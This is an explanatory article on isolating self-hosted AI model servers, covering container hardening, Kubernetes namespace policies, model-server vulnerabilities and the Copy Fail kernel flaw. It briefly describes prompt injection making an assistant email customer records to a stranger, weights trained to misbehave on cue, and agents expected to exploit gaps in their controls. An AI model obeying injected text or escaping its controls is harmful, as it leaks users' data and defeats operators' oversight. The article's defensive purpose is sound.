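# Isolating deployed AI models: containers, Kubernetes namespaces and serverless functions

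## What a serving model needs and what can go wrong

Isolating a deployed AI model means limiting what the program that runs it can do, what it can reach and how many resources it can use, and separating it from everything else on the same hardware. Any organisation that runs a model on its own or rented machines, instead of buying answers from an outside provider, has to do this. Engineers mostly use tools that predate large language models: containers, the cluster manager Kubernetes, virtual machines, firewalls and serverless platforms. Language models complicate the job because their files run to many gigabytes and they usually need a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory and a lot of driver software.

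### From start-up to the first answer

The program to isolate is the model server, which loads a model's weights and answers requests. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, stored as large files. Widely used model servers include vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server.

Suppose a company runs an assistant on a model with 8 billion weights. At 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes, so the weight files total 16 GB. Loading them onto a single GPU with 80 GB of memory leaves about 64 GB free. The server uses much of that to cache intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. The weight files are stored in private object storage, a network service that releases files only to callers with valid credentials. Requests reach the model server through a gateway, a separate program that checks who is calling, applies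 usage limits and forwards the prompt.

At start-up the server presents a credential to the object storage, downloads the 16 GB of weights, usually keeps a copy on local disk, and loads the weights into GPU memory. It then opens a network port and waits for prompts. It splits each prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), runs them through the model, and produces the answer one token at a time, often processing many users' requests in the same batch. The server also publishes metrics about its operation, and Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists request latency, token throughput and resource use among the built-in ones.

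All of this takes very few connections.

| Connection | Direction | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weight download | Model server to object storage | At start-up |
| Prompts and answers | Gateway to model server | All the time |
| Metrics | Monitoring system to model server | Every few seconds |
| Health check | Host machine to model server | Every few seconds |

Finding the storage service also takes a name lookup. Engineers call traffic into a workload ingress and traffic out of it egress. The server in the example needs very little egress, because once the weights are in GPU memory, it does not need to open any connections.

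Default settings are much looser than that. According to *Security*, vLLM's guide for operators, a PyTorch component that vLLM relies on can listen on every network interface, even when the whole deployment is on one machine. The optional API key protects only URLs under four path prefixes. Anyone who can reach the port can use other URLs to run the model without a key, pause it or, in some configurations, change its weights. A server that accepts image links fetches them itself, including from internal addresses unless the operator restricts the permitted domains. vLLM's developers therefore recommend a proxy that allows requests only to a short list of URLs, as the gateway in the example does.

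### Kernels, containers and clusters

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls hardware, memory and processes. To open a file or send data over the network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel.

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine. Most of the restrictions come from two kernel features, namespaces and cgroups. A Linux namespace limits what a process can see, such as files, users or network interfaces. A cgroup limits how much processor time, memory and other resources a group of processes can use. Containers start from an image, which packages the program with the libraries it depends on.

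Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart with help from the processor. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor. Containers share the host's kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel controls every container on the host. An escape occurs when code inside a container or virtual machine gains control of the host.

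Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of machines. It groups them into pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together on one machine, called a node. A Kubernetes namespace is a named division of the cluster to which permissions, quotas and network rules can be attached. It is unrelated to a Linux namespace. A serverless function is code that a provider starts on demand on machines the provider manages. Containers or virtual machines still isolate the function, but the provider chooses and maintains them.

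In the example, the physical machine holds the GPU. If the company rents that machine from a cloud provider, a hypervisor probably runs a virtual machine on it, and this virtual machine is the Kubernetes node and has one kernel. The node hosts a pod, the pod holds a container, and the model server is a process in the container. A Kubernetes namespace groups pods across the cluster and is not a layer in this stack, so two pods in different Kubernetes namespaces can run on the same node and share its kernel.

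### Four ways it goes wrong

A model's own files can introduce unsafe code. Some weight file formats can contain program code, and many model repositories include Python files alongside the weights. vLLM has a setting to block such code, but it has not always worked. According to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker, versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 could run code from a model repository while the server was starting, before any request arrived. GitLab lists that flaw at 8.8 on the standard ten-point severity scale. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes a separate flaw that caused vLLM to ignore the operator's explicit choice to block such code for two model types until version 0.18.0. SGLang had a comparable problem in its reranking component, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, got no response from the project's maintainers.

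The libraries inside container images pose the same danger. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, on the main Python package index, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Any image built with one of those versions would have contained the attackers' code.

Even if the model and image contain nothing malicious, a flaw in the server can also let an incoming request run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes such a flaw in vLLM's image and video handling, present from version 0.8.3 and fixed in 0.14.1. GitLab rates its severity at 9.8 and notes that it affects only deployments serving a video model, so a text-only deployment like the example would not have been vulnerable. Triton had an equally severe flaw in May 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026),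 a copy of NVIDIA's record, describes an authentication bypass that might lead to code execution in all versions before r26.03.

On July 30, 2026, CERT/CC published six flaws in SGLang that could let attackers execute code, obtain API keys or steal model weights. Most could be exploited without credentials. No patch existed on that date, and CERT/CC advised keeping the service off untrusted networks and segmenting the network around it.

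Switching to a different model server would not have helped much. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that Oligo Security found an unsafe way of receiving data that had spread from Meta's Llama software to vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and two other projects. In at least a few cases, developers had copied the code directly. NVIDIA fixed its version, which had a severity score of 8.8, while SGLang's fixes were incomplete at the time. An operator is better off assuming that any model server will have such a flaw at some point, and working out what an attacker could reach from inside it.

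Users of the same system can also harm one another. A tenant is a customer, team or user group that the operator must keep apart from others on shared infrastructure. vLLM's developers state that their server does not isolate tenants who share one server process, because it schedules their requests together and keeps their data in common caches. This can leak information through timing. The server answers faster when it has recently processed the same opening text, so response times can reveal whether another user sent a particular prompt. Research that the developers cite found this signal almost perfectly readable with openings of only eight tokens. The developers offer a secret value per tenant to keep cache entries separate, but they do not regard it as an isolation boundary.

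Ollama, a tool for self-hosting models, had a flaw before version 0.17.1 that could let an outsider read the server's memory, including API keys and other users' conversations. The flaw was rated 9.1 for severity, and The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that it likely affected more than 300,000 servers.

One tenant can also starve another of memory. By default, vLLM lets a single request generate up to 16,384 separate answers to the same prompt, but its developers suggest a cap of 64 or 128 for public services. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and four allied agencies warned in October 2026 about attackers who use up an organisation's token quota or budget.

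The last failure is theft of the example deployment's object storage credential, which lets an attacker download the weights without exploiting a flaw in the model server or accessing the GPU. Credentials also tend to spread. For example, when vLLM runs across several machines with the Ray framework, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers, including storage keys and download tokens, unless the operator lists the ones to exclude.

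Gateways concentrate the risk further, because they often hold the keys to every AI provider an organisation uses. In June 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, according to Help Net Security. The flaw let anyone with a valid key, however limited, run commands on the gateway's host; version 1.83.7 fixes it. Four months later, researchers at Check Point described two more flaws, which could give any account holder administrative control. Version 1.83.9 fixes both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway*.

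### What isolation contains

Isolation helps most with the first two failures. If hostile code is running inside the example's model server, whether it came in with the weights or with a request, a container or virtual machine separates it from the rest of the node unless a flaw in the kernel, the hypervisor or the GPU software lets it through. Network rules restrict its access to the company's other systems.

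However strong the isolation, code that controls that server can read its weights and prompts, because the server needs both in readable form to work. The operator can still influence whether this data leaves the server. Over an open connection of one gigabit per second, an attacker could copy out 16 GB of weights in a little over two minutes. Blocking egress closes this fast route, although an attacker could still smuggle data out slowly in the server's answers.

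Isolation between tenants depends on where the operator draws the boundary. A cgroup can stop one pod from taking all of a node's memory, but it can't separate two customers whose requests share a server inside one pod. vLLM's developers recommend a dedicated instance for each tenant that needs isolation. Each instance loads its own 16 GB of weights, so three tenants on the example's GPU would use 48 GB of its 80 GB before serving any requests.

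Isolation helps least with a stolen credential, since the thief can use it from somewhere else. Limiting the credential's permissions limits the damage. The principle of least privilege is to give a workload only the permissions and connections its task needs. The example's server needs permission to read one set of files, but not to list, change or delete anything. A credential that expires within an hour is also much less useful to a thief than a permanent key.

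Some failures cross no isolation boundary. In prompt injection, text that the model reads, such as a document or an email, causes it to do something its operator did not intend. Suppose the company lets its assistant look up customer records and send email. An injected instruction could make it email those records to a stranger, using two connections that the company deliberately allowed. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, notes that Kubernetes schedules workloads and keeps them apart but cannot check whether a prompt is acceptable or an answer contains a secret. A kernel or firewall likewise detects nothing abnormal about a model whose weights someone has trained to misbehave on cue.

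CNCF proposes putting a policy layer in front of the model to filter prompts and outputs and restrict the tools the model may call. That seems right, but the layer is another program to isolate. LiteLLM is the first product on CNCF's list of options.

### What the agencies ask for

The main official text on the subject is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use their own premises or private clouds to run AI systems built by someone else, especially organisations facing serious adversaries. It is not meant for those that only use a system someone else has deployed. The guidance is advisory, and CISA's announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, encourages organisations to apply it where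 applicable.

For isolation, the agencies ask operators to run models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, monitor the network, and configure firewalls with allow lists, which block all connections except those listed. They do not explain when a deployment needs a virtual machine rather than a container.

The agencies are more insistent about the weights, saying that operators should "aggressively isolate" weight storage in a protected vault, in a separate and highly restricted network zone, or with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for keeping cryptographic keys. For 16 GB of files, the practical way to use such a device is probably to encrypt the weights and keep only the key in it, which the agencies recommend elsewhere in the document. They also want two-person control over access to the weights.

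To guard against malicious models, they tell operators to verify each file's origin with signatures and checksums, and to inspect imported models in a secure development zone before running them in the enterprise environment. They assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened, so operators should also be able to cut every inbound connection to the model in an emergency.

Later publications have extended the 2024 guidance without replacing it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint advice on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance that October on the AI supply chain, through which a malicious model or library can enter a system. The NSA and agencies from six other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, joined a revised edition in March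 2026, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2026) summary of changes. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that this edition still refers readers to the 2024 document, which is good evidence that the agencies considered it current.

Two publications from 2026 deal with AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions on its own. NSA (2026) announced the first, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on April 30. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* lists excessive privileges, poor segmentation and prompt injection inherited from the underlying model among its concerns, which the 2024 text barely covers. The second, from October, is a set of practices by the US standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA for training and evaluating agents, which deployers can also apply. According to National Law Review's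 *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these practices call for least privilege, strict network allow lists, and controls designed on the expectation that the agents themselves will often find and exploit gaps.

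## The case for a hardened container

The agencies' 2024 guidance allows either a hardened container or a virtual machine. The case for using a container alone depends on who else uses the hardware. In the example deployment, one company owns the node, chooses the model, builds the image and runs everything beside it, so no one else's code should be on the machine. An attacker would have to break into the model server and then find a second flaw, in the kernel or the container software, to get further. Hardening makes that second flaw harder to reach and less useful to the attacker. It takes a page of configuration, and the server still runs directly on the host's kernel, with no extra layer between it and the GPU.

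Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for securing containerized AI applications* recommends restricted settings for AI containers in general, and sandboxed containers with their own kernels for untrusted third-party models and other high-risk code. The restricted settings matter because, by default, a container runs as root, can write to its own filesystem, keeps some risky kernel permissions and receives a credential for the Kubernetes API.

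### What each setting stops

Hardening starts with the image. A typical one includes a shell, a package manager and network tools that the server never uses but an attacker would. "Distroless" images leave these out. A model server's image can only be partly stripped down, because vLLM needs Python and several gigabytes of GPU libraries, and a Python interpreter is about as useful to an intruder as a shell.

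Operators should also pin the image by digest. The publisher can move an image tag such as `latest` to a different image at any time. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so changing a single byte produces a different digest. A company that had pinned its LiteLLM image before the malicious versions appeared in March 2026 would have kept running the old, clean one. However, pinning also keeps a bad image in place, and a pinned image gets no security fixes until someone updates the digest.

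The next setting is the user the container runs as. According to Kubernetes (2026), the kernel treats root inside a container as root on the host, so an attacker who breaks out of a root container has full control of the machine. Running the server as an ordinary user, such as user 1001, avoids this. With `runAsNonRoot: true`, Kubernetes also refuses to start a container as root. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-46680* (2026) describes a flaw in containerd, which starts containers on many Kubernetes nodes. The flaw let a crafted image run as root despite that setting. It has a severity score of 7.8, and versions 1.7.32, 2.0.9, 2.2.4 and 2.3.1 fix it. The fault lay in how containerd read the user named in the image, so specifying a user number in the pod's settings, which overrides the image, probably avoids it.

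Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities. One allows a process to change network settings, and another allows it to load kernel modules. The broadest, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, allows it to mount disks, among other things. Zihlmann shows in *Kaniko Rootless Container Builds in 2026* that without this capability, even a root process in a container can't mount the host's disk. A model server that listens on a high-numbered port needs none of these capabilities, so the operator can drop them all.

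A process can also gain privileges after it starts. Some programs, such as `su`, have a "setuid" bit that makes them run as their owner, usually root, no matter who launches them. Setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` makes the kernel ignore that bit for the server and everything it starts.

Seccomp is a kernel feature that filters system calls. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a server uses only some of them. Each call the filter blocks puts some kernel code out of an attacker's reach. Container runtimes, the programs that start containers, usually come with a default filter, and Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* shows how to request it with the value `RuntimeDefault`. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* report that the default filter blocked one of two routes through DirtyFrag, another pair of kernel flaws from 2026.

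A filter written for one server can be much tighter, but AWS warns that such profiles are difficult to create and manage without experience in Linux security. Even a tight filter does little to protect the GPU driver, because most requests to it go through a single general-purpose system call, `ioctl`, which the filter has to allow.

SELinux and AppArmor control which files, devices and sockets a process may use, whatever user it runs as. SELinux labels every process and file, and by default a process with a container's label can use only files labelled for containers. A process that escapes as root but keeps its label still can't read most of the host's files. AppArmor gets a similar result with a profile for each program. Red Hat's distributions use SELinux, while Ubuntu and Debian use AppArmor. The operator should check that one of them is active on the node, since a pod's settings can't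 make up for a kernel that has neither.

A read-only root filesystem stops an intruder from replacing the server's code or installing programs there. The server still needs somewhere to put temporary files and compiled GPU code, so the operator gives it a small writable directory with a size limit. The read-only filesystem is one of the weaker controls because an intruder can also write to that directory or work entirely in memory.

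Some settings can undo all the others. Privileged mode removes most of the restrictions. Mounting the container runtime's control socket is nearly as bad, because anyone who can use that socket can start a new container with full access to the host. Alibaba Cloud lists both among the misconfigurations that allow escapes. Mounting other host directories can expose credentials or let the container change files that the node relies on. A pod on the host's network can reach services that listen only on the node, and Kubernetes network rules often don't apply to it.

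### User namespaces

A user namespace is a Linux namespace that translates user numbers, so that root inside the container is not root on the host. Kubernetes gives each pod its own block of 65,536 host user numbers, above the range the host itself uses. If the example's pod gets the block starting at 131,072, root in the container (user 0) becomes user 131,072 on the host, and user 1001 becomes user 132,073. Neither owns anything on the node. Because the blocks don't overlap, a process that escapes from one pod can't easily interfere with another pod's files.

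Capabilities also apply only within the user namespace. A process can have `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` there without having administrative power over the host. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* states that several past vulnerabilities rated high or critical were not exploitable with the feature active.

User namespaces became stable in Kubernetes 1.36, announced on April 23, 2026. *User namespaces graduated stable in Kubernetes 1.36* traces the feature from its first alpha in version 1.25 to version 1.33, which made it available by default. Each pod still has to opt in with `hostUsers: false`.

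In practice, the node needs at least Linux 6.3, containerd 2.0 or CRI-O 1.25, and runc 1.2 or crun 1.9. Early versions had to change the owner of every file in a pod's volumes at start-up, which was very slow for large volumes. The kernel now translates ownership when it mounts the volume, which takes almost no time at any size.

Two restrictions matter for model servers. Pods with user namespaces can't mount NFS volumes, a common kind of network storage, because the Linux NFS client doesn't support the translation. An organisation that keeps its weights on an NFS share would have to copy them to the node some other way. These pods also can't use the host's network, process list or inter-process communication. *KEP-5607* proposes lifting the network restriction, and Kubernetes 1.36 includes that change in alpha. The GPU runtime adds device files and driver libraries from the host to the container,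 so operators should test GPU access with user namespaces before depending on it.

The Kubernetes developers consider this protection strong enough to let a pod with a user namespace run as root inside the container, even where the cluster's strictest standard policy would otherwise forbid it. The example's server doesn't need root, and running it as user 1001 keeps the second layer of protection.

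### Loading weights without running code

All these settings limit what hostile code can do once it is running. The operator of a model server can also remove one of the ways such code gets in.

PyTorch, the library underneath most model servers, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, which the loader carries out in order. Some instructions create simple values such as numbers, text or lists, while others import a named function and call it with arguments from the file, because many Python objects can only be rebuilt that way. The format itself doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so a file can call one that runs operating system commands during loading, before the server has answered any prompts.

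Since version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function has by default accepted only a short list of permitted functions. This filter helps, but the underlying format can still express function calls, which the safetensors format can't. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights themselves. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each should take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can check that the header makes sense and then copy the data. A bug in the loader could still cause trouble, but the format has no feature for running code.

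Alibaba Cloud recommends replacing pickle with safetensors or ONNX, a format that describes a model's computations as well as its weights. Neither format makes the Python files in a model repository safe. The vLLM flaws that let repository code run despite the operator's settings would have been just as dangerous with safetensors weights. It is safer to choose models that the server supports without extra code, and to leave any Python files out of the copy in company storage.

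Signatures let the company detect later changes to that copy. After testing a model, the company computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Before each load, a program recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. A processor that hashes one gigabyte per second takes 16 seconds to check the example's 16 GB. The signature proves only that the company approved these files, so a signed pickle file can still contain malicious code.

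An init container, which runs to completion before the main container starts, is a good place for this check. It downloads the weights, verifies them and writes them to a volume on the node. The model server then mounts that volume read-only. With write access, an intruder in the server could alter the weights. The volume survives a server crash, and Kubernetes normally restarts the server without repeating the download, so the restarted server would load the altered weights.

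The arrangement also keeps the storage credential away from the server. Only the init container needs it, and that container has exited by the time the first prompt arrives. An attacker who later takes over the server therefore won't find a credential that gives access to the company's other models.

### What a GPU server may need relaxed

Model servers often come with launch commands that loosen some of these settings, most commonly to get more shared memory. A server that splits a model across several GPUs typically runs one process per GPU, and these processes can exchange data quickly through `/dev/shm`, a memory-backed directory. Container runtimes usually limit this directory to 64 MB, and the processes can need far more.

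Many launch commands solve this by sharing the host's inter-process communication namespace with the container. That also exposes the container to the shared memory of other programs on the node, and Kubernetes doesn't allow it together with user namespaces. Mounting a larger memory-backed volume at `/dev/shm` solves the problem without sharing anything. The example's server uses a single GPU and may not need the extra memory, but a one-gigabyte volume does no harm.

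Other requests deserve more suspicion. SELinux can block access to the GPU's device files, and some instructions get around this by turning off SELinux labelling for the whole container, although a rule permitting those devices would be enough. Profilers and debuggers may need permission to trace other processes or unfiltered access to system calls, but a production server needs neither. Servers spread over several machines are harder to restrict because their fast network adapters may require a capability for locking memory, and some installations also use the host's network. Operators should grant these permissions only to the pods that need them.

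For the example deployment, the settings come to this:

```yaml
spec:
  hostUsers: false                       # root in the container is not root on the host
  automountServiceAccountToken: false    # no Kubernetes API credential by default
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true                   # refuse to start as root
    runAsUser: 1001                      # overrides the user named in the image
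    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault               # filter system calls
  containers:
  - name: model-server
    image: registry.example.com/model-server@sha256:<digest>
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false    # ignore setuid marks
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    env:
    - {name: HOME, value: /cache}        # send caches to the writable directory
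    - {name: TMPDIR, value: /cache}
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: weights, mountPath: /models, readOnly: true}
    - {name: cache, mountPath: /cache}
    - {name: shm, mountPath: /dev/shm}
  volumes:
  - name: weights                        # an init container fills this volume
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 20Gi}
  - name: cache
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 5Gi}
  - name: shm
    emptyDir: {medium: Memory, sizeLimit: 1Gi}
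```

A complete manifest would also need the init container, a GPU request, and CPU and memory limits. This one omits host mounts and host networking because a pod has neither by default. It also omits SELinux and AppArmor settings because the runtime normally applies its default profile on nodes where one of them is active. The manifest doesn't require other engineers to use the same settings, so a team also needs a way to enforce them across the cluster.

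### Copy Fail and Red Hat's test

Six days after the Kubernetes announcement, a kernel flaw tested this kind of configuration in practice. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, with help from the firm's AI-based code analysis tool. The flaw, CVE-2026-31431, lets an ordinary user become root. It affects most Linux distributions with kernels built since 2017, and CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) gives its severity as 7.8.

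An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, which a flaw in a model server can allow. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail vulnerability enables Linux root privilege escalation* (2026) adds that the attacker needs no special capabilities, no root access inside the container and no network connection. Running as user 1001 with every capability dropped would therefore not have stopped an attacker from triggering Copy Fail. Microsoft had seen only limited exploitation at that point, mostly tests of the public demonstration code, but CISA had already added Copy Fail to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

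In Red Hat's blog post *CVE-2026-31431* (first published May 4, 2026), Sean Rickerd describes testing the flaw on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. He started as a limited user in a container with a user namespace, under rules slightly looser than OpenShift's `restricted-v2` profile, and became root inside the container in under 30 seconds.

Rickerd had expected to reach the host's files from there, but every route he tried failed. He couldn't enter the host's namespaces, switch to its filesystem or load a kernel module. He was root only within his user namespace, with no useful capabilities, and SELinux and OpenShift's own rules still applied to him. He concluded that container isolation "does hold up when it's done properly", but warned that results could differ for a pod that an administrator had deployed in the default namespace, where looser rules might apply.

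This is good evidence for the hardened container, because the first barrier failed completely and the others still kept him off the host. But it is one person's experiment on one kernel version, reported in a post that promotes Red Hat's monitoring products.

Microsoft's account is harder to reconcile with Rickerd's result, because Microsoft describes SELinux and AppArmor as effectively neutralised once an attacker uses the flaw to become root. The two accounts seem to describe different situations. Microsoft's attack ends with full root on the host, whereas Rickerd became root only inside a user namespace and was still confined by SELinux. His result shows that root in a user namespace doesn't automatically lead to full root on the host, at least by the routes he tried.

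### What it meant for neighbouring containers

Rickerd looked for a direct way from his container to the host. He doesn't report trying to affect other containers, which is where the shared kernel matters most.

Linux keeps recently read file data in memory, in the page cache, to avoid rereading the disk. All containers on a host share the kernel's page cache. Copy Fail let an attacker alter the cached copy of any file they could read. The file on disk stayed the same, so CERT/CC warns that the change can evade checksums and other integrity checks.

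According to Docker (2026), the host and every other container that uses the same file also read the altered data. This includes files in shared image layers. When two containers start from the same base image, the node normally keeps one copy of that image's files for both. An attacker in one container could therefore affect programs in the other, even if the two have separate users and Linux namespaces and no network connection.

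Talos Linux is an operating system made for Kubernetes nodes. Mondoo's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx*, a copy of the Talos advisory, describes how someone who could create an ordinary pod on a worker node, with no elevated Kubernetes permissions, could gain root on the node through a privileged pod running there. The attack could start from a container whose own settings were perfect.

Google Cloud likewise warned of container escape and listed both its Standard and Autopilot clusters as affected. Autopilot's stricter defaults protected it from two other kernel flaws that Google announced in the same few days, but not from this one. Google's bulletin says "We do not recommend relying on containers as a security boundary" and recommends GKE Sandbox, Google's own product for separating containers from the host's kernel. The flaw did not affect GKE Sandbox. CERT/CC, which doesn't sell such a product,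 similarly concludes that the flaw can compromise the kernel inside a virtual machine but doesn't directly provide a way out to the host or to neighbouring tenants.

The flaw also put read-only weights at risk, because exploiting it required only permission to read a file. If two pods on a node had mounted the same weight files read-only, code in one could have changed the weights the other loaded next. Weights already in GPU memory would have been unaffected. Giving each pod its own copy, as the example does, removes that particular overlap but uses 16 GB of disk per pod.

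A suitable filter could have stopped the attack at the start. The attack depends on AF_ALG, a type of socket that gives programs access to the kernel's cryptography functions. Model servers rarely need it, but default profiles permitted it. Docker 29.4.2 blocked this socket type with seccomp. Seccomp couldn't inspect an older system call closely enough to block only the dangerous use, so Docker blocked that call altogether, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 restored the call and added AppArmor and SELinux rules that block the socket however a program requests it. On a host with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, programs can still open the socket through the older call.

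Kubernetes nodes usually run containerd or CRI-O, which have their own default profiles, so updating Docker doesn't protect them. The protection from `RuntimeDefault` in the example depends on the profile installed on the node. CERT-EU sensibly recommends blocking these sockets for all containers, including those on patched kernels. A custom filter that allowed only the socket types the server needs would have provided this protection before anyone knew about the flaw, but few operators write such filters.

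Everyone else had to wait for patches. Linux's developers had committed the fix on April 1, four weeks before the disclosure, but CERT-EU reported on April 30 that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel package. Google listed patched versions for its main node system on May 4. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), dated May 13, reports that updates for its Kubernetes nodes were available. It also says that inference endpoints on AWS's SageMaker platform would get the patched kernel if customers created, restarted or updated them after May 15. Ubuntu's *Copy Fail vulnerability fixes available* announces fixed kernels and an update that disables the vulnerable module, for all releases before 26.04.

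For the company in the example, the risk comes more from the cluster's own privileged pods than from a hostile customer on the same infrastructure. Even a node reserved for one model server usually runs a few of these pods to manage networking, storage or the GPU. A malicious request can compromise the model server, which can then threaten those pods through the shared kernel, even if the company owns everything on the node. A hardened container is still a reasonable choice for a single organisation running code it trusts, provided that it keeps privileged pods few, patches its nodes within days and can tolerate losing a node. Microsoft advises treating any code execution inside a container as a possible compromise of the whole host, and replacing the node quickly when there are signs of compromise.

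## The case for a locked-down Kubernetes namespace

The hardened container's manifest protects one pod, but later deployments can weaken or omit its settings. An engineer might loosen a restriction to debug a crash and forget to restore it, copy a launch command that shares the host's inter-process communication, or add a logging container with no security settings. In a locked-down namespace, Kubernetes checks every new pod against rules that the pod's author can't change. The example company would give the assistant's model server its own namespace, where a platform team would set the rules.

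Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* describes a separate namespace for every workload as common practice, even when one tenant runs several, because each workload then has its own identity and policies. But by default, a new namespace has no quota or network rules, and it accepts privileged pods. The platform team therefore needs a template that adds the missing restrictions to each namespace it creates. Otherwise, configurations will drift between namespaces instead of between individual workloads.

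### Who may change what

Every change to a cluster passes through the Kubernetes API server. It identifies the caller, checks the caller's permissions, usually through role-based access control (RBAC), and then runs admission checks on the content of the request. In RBAC, a Role lists the actions allowed on kinds of object in one namespace, such as creating pods or reading secrets. A RoleBinding grants that Role to people or to service accounts, which are the identities that pods use.

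The Kubernetes developers call authorization the most important type of isolation at this level, because anyone who can modify another team's objects can also turn off the policies that protect those objects. A user who can create pods in a namespace can also run code under any service account there and mount any of the namespace's secrets. A user who can run commands in existing pods can read the weights and prompts, even if the container is well hardened. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* advises strict limits on shell access to containers. In the example, engineers could read logs and metrics, but only the release pipeline could change the deployment.

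Monitoring tools that collect metrics from the kubelet, Kubernetes' agent on each node, used to need a permission that also let them run commands in the node's pods. Techzine's *Kubernetes v1.36 enhances security and AI support* reports that narrower kubelet permissions became generally available in v1.36, so these tools no longer need the broad one.

A pod that doesn't name a service account uses the one called `default`. Any role granted to `default` applies to every such pod in the namespace, so the model server should have its own account. Because the server never calls the Kubernetes API, its account needs no roles and its container needs no API token. The account is still useful because cloud providers can tie storage permissions to it.

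### What pods may ask for

RBAC controls who can create a pod, but not what the pod may contain. Kubernetes has a built-in admission check that restricts the contents by comparing each pod with one of three Pod Security Standards. Kubernetes (2021) introduced these standards as levels ranging from permissive to restrictive.

The Privileged policy allows everything and suits system pods, such as those that install GPU drivers. Baseline accepts most ordinary pods but rejects those that run privileged containers, mount host directories, or use the host's network, process list or inter-process communication. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*, Baseline is meant for operators of non-critical applications. Restricted keeps Baseline's rules and also requires a container to run as an ordinary user, drop its capabilities, block privilege escalation and use a seccomp filter.

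The example's server can meet Restricted, because requesting a GPU gives the container its device files without a host mount. But Restricted covers only part of the hardened manifest. A pod can pass with a writable root filesystem, a movable image tag, a mounted API token and no user namespace. The platform team has to write its own policies to block these, either in Kubernetes' built-in policy language or with an add-on. KodeKloud's *Demo Applying Pod Security Standards* names two add-ons, Gatekeeper and Kyverno.

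Labels on the namespace set the level and the mode. `enforce` rejects a pod that breaks the standard, `audit` records the violation in the cluster's log, and `warn` shows a message to whoever submitted the pod. A team with existing workloads would normally start with `audit` and `warn`, then turn on `enforce` once the warnings stop.

Enforcement applies to pods but not to the Deployment objects that create them, so Kubernetes can accept a Deployment whose pods it then rejects. Warnings cover both, which is a good reason to leave them on. A stricter label doesn't stop pods that are already running. Anyone who can edit the namespace's labels can lower the level, so only cluster administrators should have that permission.

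Even administrators' policies can drift, since they are normally objects in the same API. Kubernetes 1.37, announced in August 2026, moved to beta a feature that loads admission policies from files on the API server's disk (Kubernetes, 2026). Those policies apply as soon as the server starts, and they can block changes to the policies stored in the API. On a managed cluster, the cloud provider usually controls that disk, so customers depend on the provider to offer the feature.

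An admission controller can also check image signatures. After building and scanning an image, the release pipeline signs its digest. When someone deploys the image, the controller rejects the pod unless that digest has a valid signature. Google Cloud's version is called Binary Authorization, which the company also recommends for checking signatures on model files.

Requiring signed images prevents an engineer from deploying an image straight from a public registry. It would not have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026 if the company's own pipeline had installed them and signed the result. The operator also has to decide whether to accept new pods when the signature checker is down. Accepting them lets unsigned images in, while rejecting them can stop Kubernetes from replacing a failed server. Rejecting them is usually better for a namespace that holds valuable weights,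 because pods that are already running are unaffected.

### What a namespace leaves shared

All these rules govern requests to the Kubernetes API, but they don't separate the underlying machines. Pods from different namespaces can still share a kernel, so an attacker can use a flaw such as Copy Fail to get from a Restricted namespace to a privileged system pod in another namespace.

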